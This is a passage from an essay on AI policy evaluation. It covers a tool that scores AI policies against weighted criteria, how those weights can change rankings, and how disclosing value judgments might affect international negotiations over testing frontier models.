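The software cuts a policy into overlapping 200-word passages, measures how closely each passage matches the meaning of each criterion, and keeps the best match. The researchers built it with 91 policies and 24 expert interviews, then tried it on 883 other documents.

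The scores measure how much a policy addresses a topic, not whether the policy is good. Carvão and colleagues warn that the software doesn't distinguish provisions that promote something from those that restrict it or grant exemptions. A law exempting companies from safety tests could therefore get a high score for testing.

The paper is unusually open about its value judgments. It explains that it uses five of ten attributes, leaving out labor and copyright among others, and that the weights are contestable. The code is public, so anyone can change the choice of attributes and the weights. The paper doesn't add the five attributes into one total, so users have to decide for themselves how much civil rights matter compared with national security.

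Within each attribute, though, the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose proposal A scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblowers, proposal B scores 50 and 90, and they tie on everything else. With the published weights, A gets 22 points from these two criteria and B gets 21.5. If the two criteria counted equally, at 17.5% each, A would get 17.5 points and B would get 24.5.

The experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed found the numerical weights too abstract to criticize. The researchers set the weights by their own judgment, guided by the experts' other comments and by how prominent each theme was in existing policies. Using existing policies as a guide tends to bias the weights against subjects that legislators have neglected. So the tool shows its value choices, but many of them are expressed as weights that even specialists struggled to dispute.

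The weights given to different criteria are probably easier to argue about when people can see their effects. When a Florida power company began looking for a site for a new power station in 1989, its consultants drew up weighted criteria for ruling places out. According to the National Academies, the company's staff and an outside environmental group discussed the results over five rounds, and could point to a site on the map if they thought a weight was wrong. After each round, they told the consultants which factors and weights to use next.

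Delegates at the cyber meeting could use the scoring tool to compare what two draft agreements emphasize, but they would need to rewrite the tool first. It defines national security as protecting the United States and includes maintaining American leadership in AI, which a Chinese delegation would hardly accept as neutral.

### Would disclosure give obstructive states a veto?

A negotiator might object that all these procedures give the other side more to dispute. A delegation that wants no test could demand a new discussion of the baseline, then of the target networks, then of the ten-point line, and claim each time that it only wanted to be thorough.

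The National Academies concede that some parties to American risk disputes ask for more analysis just to cause delay, and that a broader process will sometimes invite this. They call for procedural safeguards but mostly leave agencies to experiment with them. They argue that hiding an issue also causes delay, because people whose concerns an analysis ignored will attack its technical quality instead. This is a judgment from experience, not a measured result, but it fits Yucca Mountain, where technical objections kept leading to new studies.

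One safeguard is to act provisionally. In 1992 and 1993, American regulators, companies and other groups negotiated limits on the chemicals that form when chlorine disinfects drinking water. They lacked basic data about untreated water, so they agreed on provisional limits, a second rule requiring large water systems to collect the data, and a plan to reconsider the limits a few years later. This deal was also overturned politically. The cyber meeting could likewise adopt a test for one year and keep using it after that until the governments agree on changes. An obstructive state could then delay improvements but not the test itself.

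The governments can also disclose value judgments that some delegations don't accept. If a delegation objects to using amateurs as the baseline, the testers can report its preferred baseline in another row of the table, but the delegation can't have the original row removed.

A state with frontier models can already refuse to let anyone test them, and disclosing the value judgments doesn't remove that power. Disclosure may give the state a better excuse for refusing, but it also makes the excuse easier to check, because other governments can see whether the disputed choice would change the verdict.

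The harder problem is that rival governments may need to stay silent about their reasons, as Sunstein described. The procedures mostly allow this, since governments have to disclose what they chose but not why. But a government might accept a threshold in a technical annex that it would reject if it had to defend the number in public, and then the test depends on keeping quiet about the threshold. That does little harm if the annex only sets how many hours the testers may work, but if it decides that hospitals in other countries don't count, those countries should hear about it before the test begins.
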